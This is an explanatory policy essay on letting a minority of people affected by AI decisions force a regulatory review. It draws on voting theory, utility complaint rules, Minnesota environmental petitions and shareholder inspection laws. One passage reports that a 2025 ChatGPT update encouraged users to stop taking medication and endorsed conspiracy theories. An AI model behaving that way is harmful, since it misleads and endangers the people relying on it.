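# Letting a minority of participants trigger regulatory review of AI decisions

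## What is a minority trigger, and why propose one for AI decisions?

A minority trigger is a rule that lets a defined minority of a group start a review that the other members cannot vote down. Legislatures, courts, companies and some regulators have long used such rules. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), a minority trigger would let a small share of the people affected by an AI system require an authority to examine the system or a decision its developer made about it. The trigger would require only a review, not a particular finding or action.

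A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims from 200,000 people a year. The system refuses 20,000 of them, and 3,000 of those refusals are wrong because it misreads the income of people who work irregular hours. Each of these 3,000 people can appeal, but only against their own refusal. A successful appeal gets the claimant the money but doesn't fix the system. The appeal tribunal considers each case separately, and the 197,000 people whom the system treated correctly have no particular reason to ask for an inquiry. Under a minority trigger, if 1,000 of the refused claimants, say, signed a request, a regulator would have to examine the system itself.

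### The parts of a trigger

Any such rule has to name an eligible group, the people who may sign or vote and who form the base for any percentage. The choice of group can matter more than the percentage. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005) imagines a body of 100 members that needs 51 present to act. If only those present and voting count, a majority can be as small as 26 and a two-thirds majority as small as 34. If all members count, the figures are 51 and 67. Changing the base therefore changes the number of votes needed more than changing the fraction does. In the benefits case, 5% of all claimants is 10,000 signatures, more than three times the number of people the system wronged, while 5% of refused claimants is 1,000, a third of the number wronged.

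Vermeule also notes that when the required share is calculated from the whole membership, staying silent has the same effect as voting no. Legislators may stay silent as a tactic, but in a group of 20,000 strangers, most may never hear that a petition exists, and their silence would still count against the review.

The threshold is the number or share of eligible people whose support starts the review. Once it is reached, the request is usually screened for evidence, eligibility or merit before a review opens. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes a "triggering standard", met by information that shows a serious possibility of error, from an "overturn standard", met only by information sufficient to reverse the decision. The paper deals with one person contesting one automated decision, but the distinction also applies to groups. If screening required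 proof at the overturn standard, signatories would have to investigate the case themselves before a review opened, without the records that only an investigator can obtain.

A mandatory trigger requires the authority to conduct a review, while a discretionary one only permits or asks it to. The idea matters mostly in its mandatory form, since people can already ask for a review.

The rule must also specify what happens to the decision during the review. The agency might keep using the system, reconsider the signatories' own claims by hand, or switch the system off. An automatic shutdown would give signatories much more power, because 1,000 people could then hold up payments to everyone else. A trigger meant only to start a review would leave the system running unless the authority separately ordered a halt.

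### Appeals, votes and vetoes

Refused claimants can already be heard through individual appeals, so the case for a trigger depends on what it would add. In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans within the public Medicare programme, often require approval before they pay for treatment. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* reports an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, which found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

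That works out at roughly 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million denials that nobody contested. We can't assume that 80.7% of the uncontested denials were also wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if only one in ten was wrong, about 360,000 errors went uncorrected, nearly as many as appeals corrected. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports newer figures that show the same pattern. Appeals are rare, and 67% of those in Medicare Advantage succeed. None of these figures isolates decisions made by AI, but they are evidence of how well appeals can check any mass decision process.

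A majority vote fails because an automated system often harms only a few people, and everyone else can outvote them.

People most easily confuse a minority trigger with a minority veto, which lets a minority stop an institution from acting. The US Senate filibuster is a familiar example. As the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar explains in *America's Unwritten Constitution*, 41 senators can keep a typical bill from a final vote even if the other 59 are eager to end debate. A minority trigger gives its users no power to stop anything and only lets them make an institution take up a question it would otherwise have left alone.

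### The argument for submajority rules

The main theoretical defence of such rules is Vermeule's *Submajority Rules* (2005). Vermeule calls a rule "submajority" if it lets fewer than half of the voters change the status quo. Scholars had written a great deal about supermajority rules, which protect a minority by letting it block change, but very little about submajority rules. Vermeule thought they had assumed that submajority rules did not exist, had no merits, or could not last.

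Minority triggers already exist. The US Constitution lets one fifth of the members present in either house of Congress force a roll-call vote, which records how each member voted. The Seven Member Rule lets a minority of the members of designated congressional committees require the executive branch to disclose information. Minority members of House committees may call witnesses at hearings. In some American states, a set fraction of the electorate can put a question on the ballot or force a recall election. In many international organisations, a defined minority of members can call an emergency session.

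The best-known example is the US Supreme Court's rule of four. The Court chooses most of its own cases, and four of the nine justices are enough to take one. The rule is a custom, not required by the Constitution, any statute or the Court's published rules. It is one of several internal voting rules, which require from three to six votes according to *The Rise and Fall of the Self-Regulatory Court*. It is meant to keep a majority of five from controlling which questions the Court hears. A justice can still vote against hearing a case for fear of losing it, however, and *A Rule of Four?*, by Palmer, Montgomery and colleagues, examines this tactic. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that if four justices find a legal question important, that is ample proof of its importance. The Court has also been careful to treat a refusal to hear a case as meaning only that fewer than four justices wanted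 it, which does not indicate whether the lower court was right. Likewise, if a petition against an AI system falls short of its threshold, that should not be taken to indicate whether the system's decisions were right.

According to Vermeule, these rules all let a minority force public accountability on a majority, to the benefit of the whole institution. For example, one fifth of the members can demand a roll call, which makes every member vote by name but leaves the outcome to the majority.

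One objection is that a majority can undo whatever the minority has done. If 40% of a body can put an item on the agenda, the other 60% can take it off again. Vermeule replies that other rules and norms can protect the minority's step from reversal, and often do. Alternatively, the institution can limit submajority rules to steps that are irreversible or hard to reverse. The clearest example is releasing information, because a document can't be made secret again once newspapers have printed it.

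For AI decisions, the reply about irreversible steps favours triggers with lasting effects. A trigger that leads to a published account of how the benefits system treats irregular income has a lasting effect, even if the agency disputes all of it. A temporary suspension may not, because the agency can switch the software back on the following month.

Amar makes a related point, that the rule of four operates within majority rule. Four votes will ordinarily carry a case through full briefing and oral argument, but five justices can dismiss any case on the docket at any time, over the objection of the other four. The rule works because the five usually refrain, which is an example of Vermeule's protection by norm. A new regulator would have no century of custom behind it, so a statute would have to supply the restraint. Amar's point also helps answer the complaint that minority triggers are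 undemocratic, because an elected legislature would pass the rule by majority and could repeal it the same way.

This theory does not fit the benefits agency exactly. Vermeule was writing about bodies whose members all vote, where the majority that has to answer to the minority could also reverse it. Here that power belongs to the agency or the regulator, not to the 197,000 correctly treated claimants. Officials would therefore answer to claimants, and the risk of reversal becomes the risk that officials close the file early. This is more likely if the regulator has come to serve the bodies it oversees (regulatory capture). Refused claimants, unlike senators, also mostly do not know one another or what is on the agenda.

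### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long asked how officials learn that something has gone wrong. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects agencies' work for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to report problems, and responds to their reports. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms because they took less time and effort and pointed to problems that mattered to someone, and that critics were wrong to think Congress had neglected its duties.

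Later work complicated this, since Congress does a great deal of routine oversight that no particular alarm set off. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to the subject in *Learning from Oversight* because scholars still disagreed about whether oversight works at all, and some saw no difference between delegating to expert agencies and abdicating.

A minority trigger starts a regulatory review of an automated system once a minimum number of participants have reported a problem. The minimum is there because a single complaint is hard to interpret. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, observe that one person's bad experience need not mean the system is at fault, whereas many similar reports may. They compare two American reporting schemes whose administrators chose to use reports differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau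 passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has followed from the complaints taken together, even though academics have found troubling trends in the same data. Administrators of the vaccine reporting system VAERS look for side effects that turn up more often than a baseline rate, and an elevated rate leads to further investigation.

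There is decent evidence that complaints are informative. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites an analysis of nursing homes in which investigated complaints predicted how the homes did at later inspections. It also warns of bias in who complains, which would carry over to a trigger based on the number of people complaining. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) tested a statistical method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, and the method needed comparatively few reports to identify the groups that suffered disproportionate harm.

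But people can only trigger a review if they know that AI is involved in a decision about them. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The Comptroller's press release, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that job applicants often do not know that an AI tool is screening them. A mandatory trigger would address the mishandled complaints by requiring the department to respond. It would not help applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about, and it would be harder to use than an ordinary complaint because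 they would also have to find one another.

So a trigger is a poor substitute for inspection, and the danger is that a regulator will treat it as one. An agency short of staff might well decide that silence from the public means nothing is wrong. *The Interaction of Democratic Mechanisms* (Vermeule, 2009) considers how small institutional devices, including submajority rules, can complement or replace one another.

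### Which decisions are AI decisions?

The term "AI decision" covers two rather different things. One is a decision about an individual that an AI system makes or largely shapes, such as refusing a benefit or loan or rejecting a job application. This includes decisions that an official signs, if the official merely passes on what the software recommended. For these decisions, the eligible group is fairly easy to define, because the organisation has a list of the people it decided about.

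The other is a developer's decision about a model, such as whether to release, change or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and about a week later the company reversed the change. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked partly by luck. The fault affected nearly every user and led to funny or alarming posts, so social media brought the reports together. They contrast this with Reddit posts describing severe delusions after long use of ChatGPT, which drew no comparable response, though that problem was also harder to fix.

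No rule required OpenAI to act in either case. A minority trigger could have created one, but the eligible group is harder to define. It might include every user, users and their families, or people who have never used the product but live with its effects. Even 1% of hundreds of millions of users is more people than most campaigns attract. Some harms are also too diffuse for any one person to trace, which is why public-interest groups often contest AI systems on behalf of whole populations, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes.

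### Does any AI law contain such a percentage?

No prominent AI law or published proposal appears to let a set percentage of affected people force a review, though a lesser-known draft bill may contain such a provision.

Several schemes come close to a minority trigger, and the European Union's AI Act is the most developed. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticized the first draft for giving affected people no right to complain to the authorities that would enforce it, and for lacking any "bottom-up force" to hold regulators to account. The current Act has more openings, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four ways outsiders can bring information to the authorities: formal warnings from a scientific panel, reports from whistleblowers, complaints from citizens, and complaints from companies that build on someone else's model. None of the four is triggered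 by a set share of the people affected.

Technology law has many numerical thresholds, but they measure the company or the product. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses rules that apply once a developer has used a given amount of computing power to train a model, and compares them with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those users bring a platform under closer scrutiny merely by using it, without being asked whether they want that scrutiny.

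*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended requiring developers to report harmful events, allowing users to report them too, and having the government periodically review the reports in aggregate. Those reports could inform a trigger, but the recommendation doesn't include one. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative that Oldham (2026) proposed, does include a trigger for urgent review of the definition of which AI systems are powerful enough to regulate. A majority of the commissioners (four of seven) or the governor can start the review, and the appearance of a system with plainly dangerous abilities can also start it. The emergency procedure doesn't give workers or users that power.

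The closest proposal comes from Dai and colleagues. Their scheme combines reports from an affected population and leads to action once the reports meet a condition. However, that condition is a pattern in the reports, and whoever runs the scheme decides which pattern counts. The operator could be the AI's developer, which might ignore the result. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

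## Which regulators must already act when a small group asks?

Utility regulation has the closest working precedents for letting a minority trigger review of AI decisions. Like benefit claimants, most water and electricity customers don't know one another and can't switch providers. In Texas and Maine, a small number of them can still make a state commission examine a utility. Minnesota residents can petition for an environmental review of a construction project, and they have recently used that right against data centres.

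### Texas water rates

*Water Rates and Services*, a chapter of the Texas Water Code, treats water companies as monopolies that need regulation in place of competition. A company that wants to change its rates must write to every customer at least 35 days beforehand, comparing the old and new bills for 5,000 and 10,000 gallons of water and explaining how to complain. It must also file an application with its regulator, including figures to support the change. The regulator is normally the city's governing body for customers inside a city and the state's Public Utility Commission for everyone else.

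Customers then have until 90 days after the new rates take effect to complain. The regulator must set a hearing if it receives complaints in that time from 1,000 affected customers or 10% of them, whichever is fewer. A complaint from one affected municipality has the same effect. The regulator can also call a hearing on its own initiative within 120 days.

Protesting takes little effort. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Processing and Hearing Requirements for an Application to Change Rates* (2020), a protest must clearly state that the customer objects to a particular rate change and give the customer's name and service address. The customer doesn't have to offer evidence that the increase is unjustified. The commission counts bill-payers, so a landlord who receives 40 bills gets one signature, as does a couple who share a bill.

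The formula requires protests from 10% of customers, up to a cap of 1,000. The threshold is therefore 50 protests for a utility with 500 customers and 1,000 for utilities with 10,000 or 200,000, which is only 0.5% of customers at the largest. In practice, protests are needed to trigger a hearing only at the 500-customer utility. Once a company has 10,000 connections, the regulator must begin a hearing within 30 days of the new rates taking effect, whether or not anyone has complained. The cap has almost no effect, because 10% of a smaller company's customers will rarely exceed 1,000.

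Companies with fewer than 500 connections can avoid the trigger by applying for an increase of up to 5% a year without a hearing. They can do this at most four times between full rate cases, for a compounded increase of up to about 22%.

Texas routinely examines large companies and relies on customers to report problems with most of the others. Similarly, an AI regulator could automatically review the systems that decide about the most people and let participants trigger reviews of the many smaller systems it has no time to inspect. But as the 5% exemption shows, harm that arrives in small steps may never qualify for a review.

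The company can charge the new rates while the case runs, but it must refund customers if the commission finally approves lower ones. Alternatively, the commission may suspend the increase for up to 265 days, or somewhat longer if the hearing is long. If it hasn't decided by then, the increase counts as approved, although the hearing can continue. A refund is a good remedy for an overpayment. It would also work for a wrongly refused benefit, but not for a job that has gone to somebody else.

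Reaching the threshold costs customers less than the hearing that follows. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *A Customer Guide to the Public Hearing Process*, a full hearing generally lasts several days, usually in Austin, and may involve sworn witnesses and cross-examination. Customers who take part can't directly recover their expenses and may have to pay a share of the court reporter's fee. The law also allows hearing costs to be included in rates, so customers who force a hearing may pay for some of the company's case as well as their own.

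The company has to document its request, and the commission's own lawyer, financial examiner and engineer check it. A separate state office can represent household customers as a class. Many of the people an AI system has refused would need at least that much help, since they can't inspect the software themselves.

Texas has other thresholds for appeals against rates that have already been approved. Those who can appeal include customers of nonprofit water corporations and people who buy water from a city but live outside it. People in the second group cannot vote for the council that sets their rates, so they are perhaps the closest match to people who are affected by an AI system but have no say over its owner. An appeal needs signatures from 10,000 eligible customers or 10% of them, whichever is fewer, within 90 days. The commission then hears the case from the beginning and sets the rate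 that the council should have set.

For gas, the Texas Legislature's *Appeal by Ratepayers Outside Municipality* requires signatures from 10,000 or 5% of a city utility's customers outside the city, whichever is less. These appeals go to the state's railroad commission, which regulates gas. Both kinds of appeal allow only one signature per bill-payer.

| Eligible customers | Protests for a hearing on new water rates | Signatures to appeal a water rate | Signatures to appeal a city's gas rate |
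|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (hearing is automatic) | 1,000 | 500 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 (hearing is automatic) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Petitioners can't tell whether they have reached a required percentage unless they know how many people it applies to. A Texas city that sells water outside its limits must therefore tell anyone who asks, free of charge, how many outside customers it has. It must also supply a list of their names for a reasonable fee, though it may give an address only if the customer has asked for disclosure. In the benefits example, only the agency knows who the 20,000 refused claimants are. A list of their names would be far more sensitive than a list of water customers, so the agency would probably have to forward the petition to them instead of releasing their names.

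### Maine's ten-person complaint

Under the Maine Legislature's *§1302. Complaints*, ten "aggrieved" persons can file a written complaint against a utility of any size. They can complain that its rates are unreasonable or unjustly discriminatory, that its service is inadequate, or that any "practice or act" of the utility is unreasonable. The Public Utilities Commission "shall" investigate once it is satisfied that the petitioners are responsible. The Maine rule covers much more than the Texas rule, and would presumably include a utility's use of an automated system.

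The commission notifies the utility, which has 10 days to respond. The commission may then dismiss the complaint if the utility has taken adequate steps to remove the cause or if the complaint has no merit. Otherwise it must promptly set a date for a public hearing, though it can let the two sides try to settle first. If they don't settle, it must decide within nine months of the filing.

The statute's "shall" is weaker than it sounds, because the commission can dismiss a complaint after reading little more than the complaint and the utility's reply. The State of Maine's *How to File a Complaint* calls the ten-person complaint a "powerful tool" because of the limits on dismissal, but it describes the commission's duty as to "consider an investigation", which is weaker than the statute's wording. In practice, the commission must consider a ten-person complaint but can dismiss it on the merits,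 so the rule's usefulness depends on how strictly the commission screens complaints.

Ten people also have to qualify as aggrieved. Employees of a paper mill once complained about how Central Maine Power (CMP), the state's largest utility, treated the mill, according to the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly. The commissioners couldn't agree on whether the employees were aggrieved, so they took up the matter under their own general powers instead. An AI rule would raise the same question about, for example, the family of someone a system had refused care.

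Maine's highest court considered the limits on dismissal in *Ed Friedman et al. v. Public Utilities Commission et al*, a dispute over electricity meters, in an opinion by Levy (2012). In February 2010 the commission had approved Central Maine Power's (CMP's) plan to put wireless "smart" meters on all 550,000 of its customer accounts. Several groups of customers filed ten-person complaints about privacy and the health effects of the meters' radio emissions. The commission combined the complaints into one investigation but confined it to whether customers should be able to refuse a meter. In mid-2011 it ordered CMP to offer two alternatives for an extra charge.

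Ed Friedman and 18 other customers filed a new complaint that July. They objected to the charge and to the commission's own orders, cited new evidence on radio emissions, and asked the commission to stop further installation. The commission dismissed the whole complaint in August without a hearing, saying that it had already resolved these issues and that CMP was carrying out its orders.

A year after the complaint, the court partly disagreed. It set aside the dismissal of the health and safety complaint because the commission had treated the safety of the meters as resolved without ever deciding it. The commission had explicitly declined to do so, saying among other things that it lacked the expertise and that a federal agency was the proper body. The court added that the commission could consider other agencies' findings. It upheld the dismissal of the privacy and trespass complaints because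 the commission had dealt with those earlier.

An AI statute could usefully adopt Levy's reasoning, so that a regulator that refused a petition because it had already reviewed the system would have to point to a finding on the alleged fault. The statute would also need to address the scope of the review. In the earlier investigation, the complainants had asked whether the meters were safe, but the commission chose to examine whether people could opt out. If the statute doesn't define the scope, a regulator can likewise answer an easier question than the one the petitioners asked.

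The complaint against the commission failed because the statute covers only complaints against utilities. Customers who suspect regulatory capture would have to go to court or the legislature.

Ten signers is a very low threshold for a company of CMP's size, equal to one for every 55,000 accounts. In late 2019, according to the Bangor Daily News, groups of customers began filing nearly identical complaints asking the commission to replace CMP with another utility. Members of a Facebook group had written a template and encouraged others to gather signatures, and one woman collected hers near a polling place on Election Day. An organiser said repeated filings would get the commission's attention and stop CMP from having single complaints dismissed on technical grounds. CMP's lawyer called this "plainly an abuse of the 10-person complaint process".

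The charge is partly fair, because there were at least three copies of a complaint that could have been filed once, and the organiser expected three more. But CMP had botched the introduction of a new billing system two years earlier, and the state's Public Advocate, who represents utility customers, had told the commission only the month before that the problems persisted. The complainants also wanted CMP's right to operate revoked, an extreme remedy that the trigger could not give them. Ten signatures could lead to an investigation, but the commission's spokesman knew of no case in which it had revoked a utility's right to operate. The tactic therefore mostly created extra paperwork, which a rule for merging duplicate petitions would have reduced.

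Other ten-person complaints against CMP led to investigations. One by a former state legislator led the commission to investigate the company's rates in July 2018, and another in 2019 led it to investigate reliability in several rural communities. The commission's spokesman said it had investigated many such complaints over the years and had not seen repeated filing before. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many complaints Maine customers have filed, or how many the commission has investigated or upheld, so it's hard to say how often a threshold of ten produces false alarms.

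A 2026 case shows an ordinary use of the rule. *Maine Public Utilities Commission Opens Investigation of Bar Harbor's New Water Rates* (Jones, 2026) reports that Bar Harbor raised its water rates by about 35% from April 1, after ten years without a change. In March, ten residents complained that the new rates charged large users less per unit than small ones, and that the town had not been open about the process. The commission opened an investigation on August 4, and the Public Advocate asked to join the next day.

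The commission also noticed that the town's newspaper notice had left out customers' right to petition for an investigation. It took a determined organiser to use that right. The lead complainant, Charles Sidman, had already led a citizens' initiative on cruise ships. Customers waited about five months for the investigation to open and were paying the new rates for four of them.

### Minnesota's petition for environmental review

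Minnesota requires more signatures than Maine and also requires evidence. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Environmental Impact Statements* (2025), 100 people can petition for an environmental assessment worksheet, a short document that sets out the facts needed to decide whether a project requires a full environmental impact statement. They must apply before the project has final approval and attach material evidence that the project's nature or location could lead to significant environmental effects.

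The petition goes to the Minnesota Environmental Quality Board, which coordinates environmental review in the state. The board accepts maps, photographs, newspaper articles and letters from experts as evidence, but petitioners must attach the documents themselves, not links to them. The board's staff check within five business days that the petition is complete. They then send it to the public body responsible for the project, often the city or county considering the permits. That body has 15 working days to decide whether to order a worksheet, and can get 15 more.

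Until the regulator decides whether to order a worksheet, nobody may start the project or give it final approval. If the regulator orders one, the halt continues until the review is over. Anyone aggrieved by the decision can appeal it to the state court of appeals within 30 days.

The signatures and evidence therefore guarantee petitioners a temporary halt to the project and a decision on whether to review it, but the city or county makes that decision. Of the three states, Minnesota gives petitioners the most short-term power over a project, though they arguably have the least assurance that anyone will examine it. The halt also gives opponents a reason to file even when they expect to lose.

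Unlike Maine, Minnesota publishes figures on its petitions. In *Minnesota Environmental Review Performance Report 2025*, Krzenski and Lerohl (2026) counted 13 complete petitions in 2025, one of which (8%) led to a worksheet. Over the previous nine years, the rate ranged from 8% in 2019 to 43% in 2023. In five of the 13 cases, the responsible body found the project exempt from review.

With a threshold of 100 people, the whole state had only 13 to 15 complete petitions a year from 2023 to 2025, which is some evidence against fears of a flood of petitions. The required evidence and paperwork probably keep the number down, because 60% of the petitions completed in 2024 had needed more than one attempt. In 2025, after the board simplified its guidance and offered a template, only one of the 13 did.

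The low success rate could mean that most petitions are weak, or that cities are reluctant to delay projects they want. Krzenski and Lerohl say they can't identify meaningful trends because each body decides case by case. Some petitions do succeed. In March 2026, for example, Fillmore County ordered a worksheet for a project called the Bruening Pit, according to the Minnesota Environmental Quality Board's *Environmental review project notices* (2026).

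In 2025 the Minnesota legislature changed who can sign a petition but kept the requirement of 100 signers. Signers could previously live or own property anywhere in the state, according to a fact sheet from the Minnesota Environmental Quality Board (2025). Since July 1, 2025, they must live or own property in the county where the project would be, or in one that borders it. All four petitions filed in the rest of that year met the new requirement, but four is too few to judge the effect, and the figures don't include petitions that people gave up on.

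A requirement that petitioners live nearby makes some sense for building projects, since noise and traffic are local. But an AI system that decides claims across a country can harm people who live far apart, and the same requirement would divide them into separate groups.

The same fact sheet proposed letting tribal governments petition without collecting signatures, but the amended statute contains no such provision. The proposal resembled the Texas rule that lets a single municipality force a hearing, because a request from a representative body would have replaced a count of individuals.

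Petitioners have used the Minnesota procedure against a data centre project. On October 6, 2025, the city council of Hermantown approved an environmental study covering a 403-acre site. Petitioners objected that the study had described light industrial use and never specified a data centre. The board received their petition on October 17 and, according to its covering letter in the Minnesota Environmental Quality Board's *Petition for an Environmental Assessment Worksheet for the Hermantown Data Center Project* (2025), chose the city to decide on it. KAXE's *Public petition against Hermantown data center pumps brakes on project* (2025) reports that two of the developer's permits then came off the planning commission's agenda. The council now had to judge whether the project needed further review, although it had approved the study itself and had voted on October 20 to rezone the land.

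The City of Hermantown responded to the petition on December 3, about six weeks after receiving it. Krzenski and Lerohl report that the responsible bodies found two petitions in 2025 exempt because a study of this kind already covered the projects. Hermantown's was presumably one of them.

The city redid its study in 2026 with Google, the company behind the project, but the petition contributed little to that decision. The city had received a lawsuit in November 2025, and days later the developer withdrew its applications to allow more public discussion. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA), a campaign group, says in *Ensuring data center development follows Minnesota law* that it agreed to pause its own lawsuit while the city updated the study.

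In Pine Island, where Google is behind another proposed data centre, litigation again led to a new environmental review. MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) describes a settlement that requires a new assessment supervised by the state's Pollution Control Agency. A petition could not have guaranteed that a state agency would supervise the work.

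A petition in Monticello had different results for two proposed developments. The Minnesota Environmental Quality Board published the city's response in April 2026. The city treated the Monticello Technology Campus as exempt because its environmental review was already complete. The city had received no permit applications for the Scannell Technology Park, so that petition stays in force for a year from March 9, and nobody can give final approval to a substantially similar project during that time.

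These petitions concern the buildings' effects on, for example, wetlands, noise and water, not what the computers inside decide. They are still a fair test of the procedure. Exempting projects that have already been reviewed is reasonable, but it shuts people out if the earlier review never mentioned their concern. The Maine court rejected much the same approach when the commission tried it with smart meters.

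### Workplace thresholds

Under US labour law, the National Labor Relations Board will generally hold an election on union representation once 30% of the employees in the proposed bargaining unit have signed in support. The union then needs a majority of the votes cast to win. The 30% threshold is far higher than any in the utility rules, partly because an election involves everyone in the unit.

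In Great Britain, a much smaller share of employees can make a more limited demand. Under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, employees of an organisation with at least 50 staff can require it to negotiate arrangements for informing and consulting them about major decisions. In April 2020 the government cut the share who must ask from 10% to 2%, but kept the minimum of 15 people.

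In a company of 1,000 people, the number of employees needed to make a request fell from 100 to 20. It stayed at 15 in a company of 100, as it did for every employer with 150 staff or fewer, so the change had no direct effect on the smallest employers. There seems to be no solid evidence of how many more requests followed. If a statute on AI decisions combined a percentage with a fixed minimum, lowering the percentage would likewise make no difference in small deployments.

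British employees can send their request to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, which tells the employer how many people have signed without revealing their names. Texas protesters and Minnesota petitioners have to give their names and addresses. The British arrangement would be much safer for workers who want a review of software that their employer uses to schedule or grade them.

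## What do shareholder rules show?

Shareholders in many countries can ask the state or a court to investigate a company even when the majority would prefer not to. Like a minority trigger for AI decisions, these rules lead first to a report on what happened. Some date to the 1850s, so there is a long record of where lawmakers set the threshold and what conditions they attached.

### State inspectors

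The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856*, which is in the Irish Statute Book because Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, let shareholders request an inspection of their company. They applied to the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for companies, which could send inspectors. The applicants had to be one fifth of the shareholders "in Number and Value", which apparently meant a fifth of the people holding a fifth of the shares. This would have prevented an inspection at the request of one rich investor or of a large group with few shares between them.

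Six years later Parliament dropped the headcount requirement for most companies. The *Companies Act, 1862* (Irish Statute Book) let members holding one fifth of the shares apply for an inspection, or one third if the company was a bank. The Act gives no reason for the higher figure, but news of an inspection might have made depositors rush to withdraw their money. Companies without shares kept a headcount requirement of one fifth of the members.

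The Irish Statute Book records that by 1908 the threshold for ordinary companies had fallen to one tenth of the shares, while banks stayed at one third. Company officers had to give inspectors books and documents and answer their questions on oath, and risked a fine of up to £5 for each refusal. The applicants could have a copy of the inspectors' report.

By 1985, UK law again let shareholders qualify by their number as an alternative to the shares they held. Under the *Companies Act 1985*, either 200 members or the holders of one tenth of the shares can apply. In a company with 100,000 shareholders, 200 members are only 0.2% of the total.

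Other countries adapted the British rule. Malaysia's *Companies Act 1965* has the same pair of thresholds and also lets lenders apply if they hold one fifth of the company's debentures. Singapore modelled its company law on that Act two years later. Ireland moved the decision from a minister to a court. Its *Companies Act, 1990* let 100 members, the holders of one tenth of the paid-up capital, or a single director or creditor apply. Ireland's *Companies Act 2014* keeps the 100-member threshold for public limited companies.

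| Law | Threshold for a company with shares | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1856 | One fifth of shareholders, by number and value | Board of Trade |
| UK, 1862 | One fifth of shares (banks: one third) | Board of Trade |
| UK, 1908 | One tenth of shares (banks: one third) | Board of Trade |
| Malaysia, 1965 | 200 members or one tenth of shares | Minister |
| UK, 1985 | 200 members or one tenth of shares | Minister |
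| Ireland, 1990 | 100 members or one tenth of paid-up capital | Court |

Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee an inspection under any of these laws, because the authority "may" appoint inspectors but doesn't have to. That wording is weaker than the "shall" in Maine's rule on utility complaints.

Applicants in Britain must also support their request with evidence that they have good reason for it. In 1908 they also had to show that they had no malicious motive, a test that the 1985 Act omits. A strict minister could use the evidence test to reject shareholders who lack evidence that only an inspector could find.

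The authority can then demand security for costs, which is money that applicants put up in advance towards the cost of the investigation. The British limit is £5,000, or £25 each for 200 applicants, although the minister can change it. The Irish limit in 1990 was £100,000, or £1,000 each for 100 applicants. In 1908 the applicants paid for the whole investigation unless the Board of Trade ordered the company to pay. Most people who have just lost a benefit could not accept such terms, though a large investor might.

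Nobody seems to have published a count of how often shareholders have used the British right. The Cayman Islands still have a threshold of one fifth of the shares, and the law firm Appleby's *Appointment of inspectors in the Cayman Islands* describes the procedure there as "rarely used in practice". Rare use could mean that the conditions put shareholders off, or that those with good evidence don't need the right, since a British minister can appoint inspectors without an application from them.

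### Investigations ordered by a court

Germany's special audit is closer to a mandatory trigger. Brügmann (2026) explains in *Application for a special audit at the AGM* that shareholders normally propose the audit at a general meeting first. If the majority votes it down, shareholders who together hold 1% of the share capital, or €100,000 of it, can ask a court to appoint an independent auditor. The court must do so if the facts justify a suspicion of dishonesty or of a gross breach of the law or the company's articles. The company pays for the audit. In a company with a share capital of €100 million, holders of 0.1% can therefore get an audit that everyone else voted against, if the facts justify such a suspicion.

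Until a reform in 2005, applicants needed 10% of the capital or €1 million of it, ten times the current threshold. The effect of that change is unclear without a count of special audits before and after.

A recent case was decided on the evidence rather than the threshold. An activist investor wanted an audit of a loan that a company had made to its majority shareholder two months after the shareholder acquired shares in the company. The investor suspected that the loan had financed the share purchase, which German law restricts. In a preliminary order of January 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal said that "positive facts are generally required" and that pointing to unexplained circumstances is not enough. Neither the timing of the loan nor the lack of an outside legal review was sufficient. The court added that a reasonable doubt about how to interpret the law does not amount to a gross breach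 of it.

Brügmann, a corporate lawyer, expects the order to curb speculative requests for audits and notes that an audit can badly damage a company's reputation. That concern is fair, and the order does not come from Germany's highest court. But the same test would exclude many justified complaints about AI. Someone refused a benefit usually can't find out how the software reached that decision. Showing that the agency had never tested the system wouldn't help either, if a regulator treated a missing check the way the Berlin court treated the missing legal review. The test would also be hard to meet because courts have yet to interpret much of the law on AI.

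Claimants' one advantage over the investor in Berlin is that they can pool what they know. A pattern of similar refusals is a positive fact, and a screening rule for AI petitions could explicitly accept it as one.

The Netherlands has a similar route, the inquiry procedure, which is heard by the specialised Enterprise Section of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. *Rights of minority shareholders in the Netherlands* (Doorman and Timmerman, 2002) listed the right to request an inquiry among those that required 10% of the issued capital. Trade unions with members at the company can also apply, without owning shares in it.

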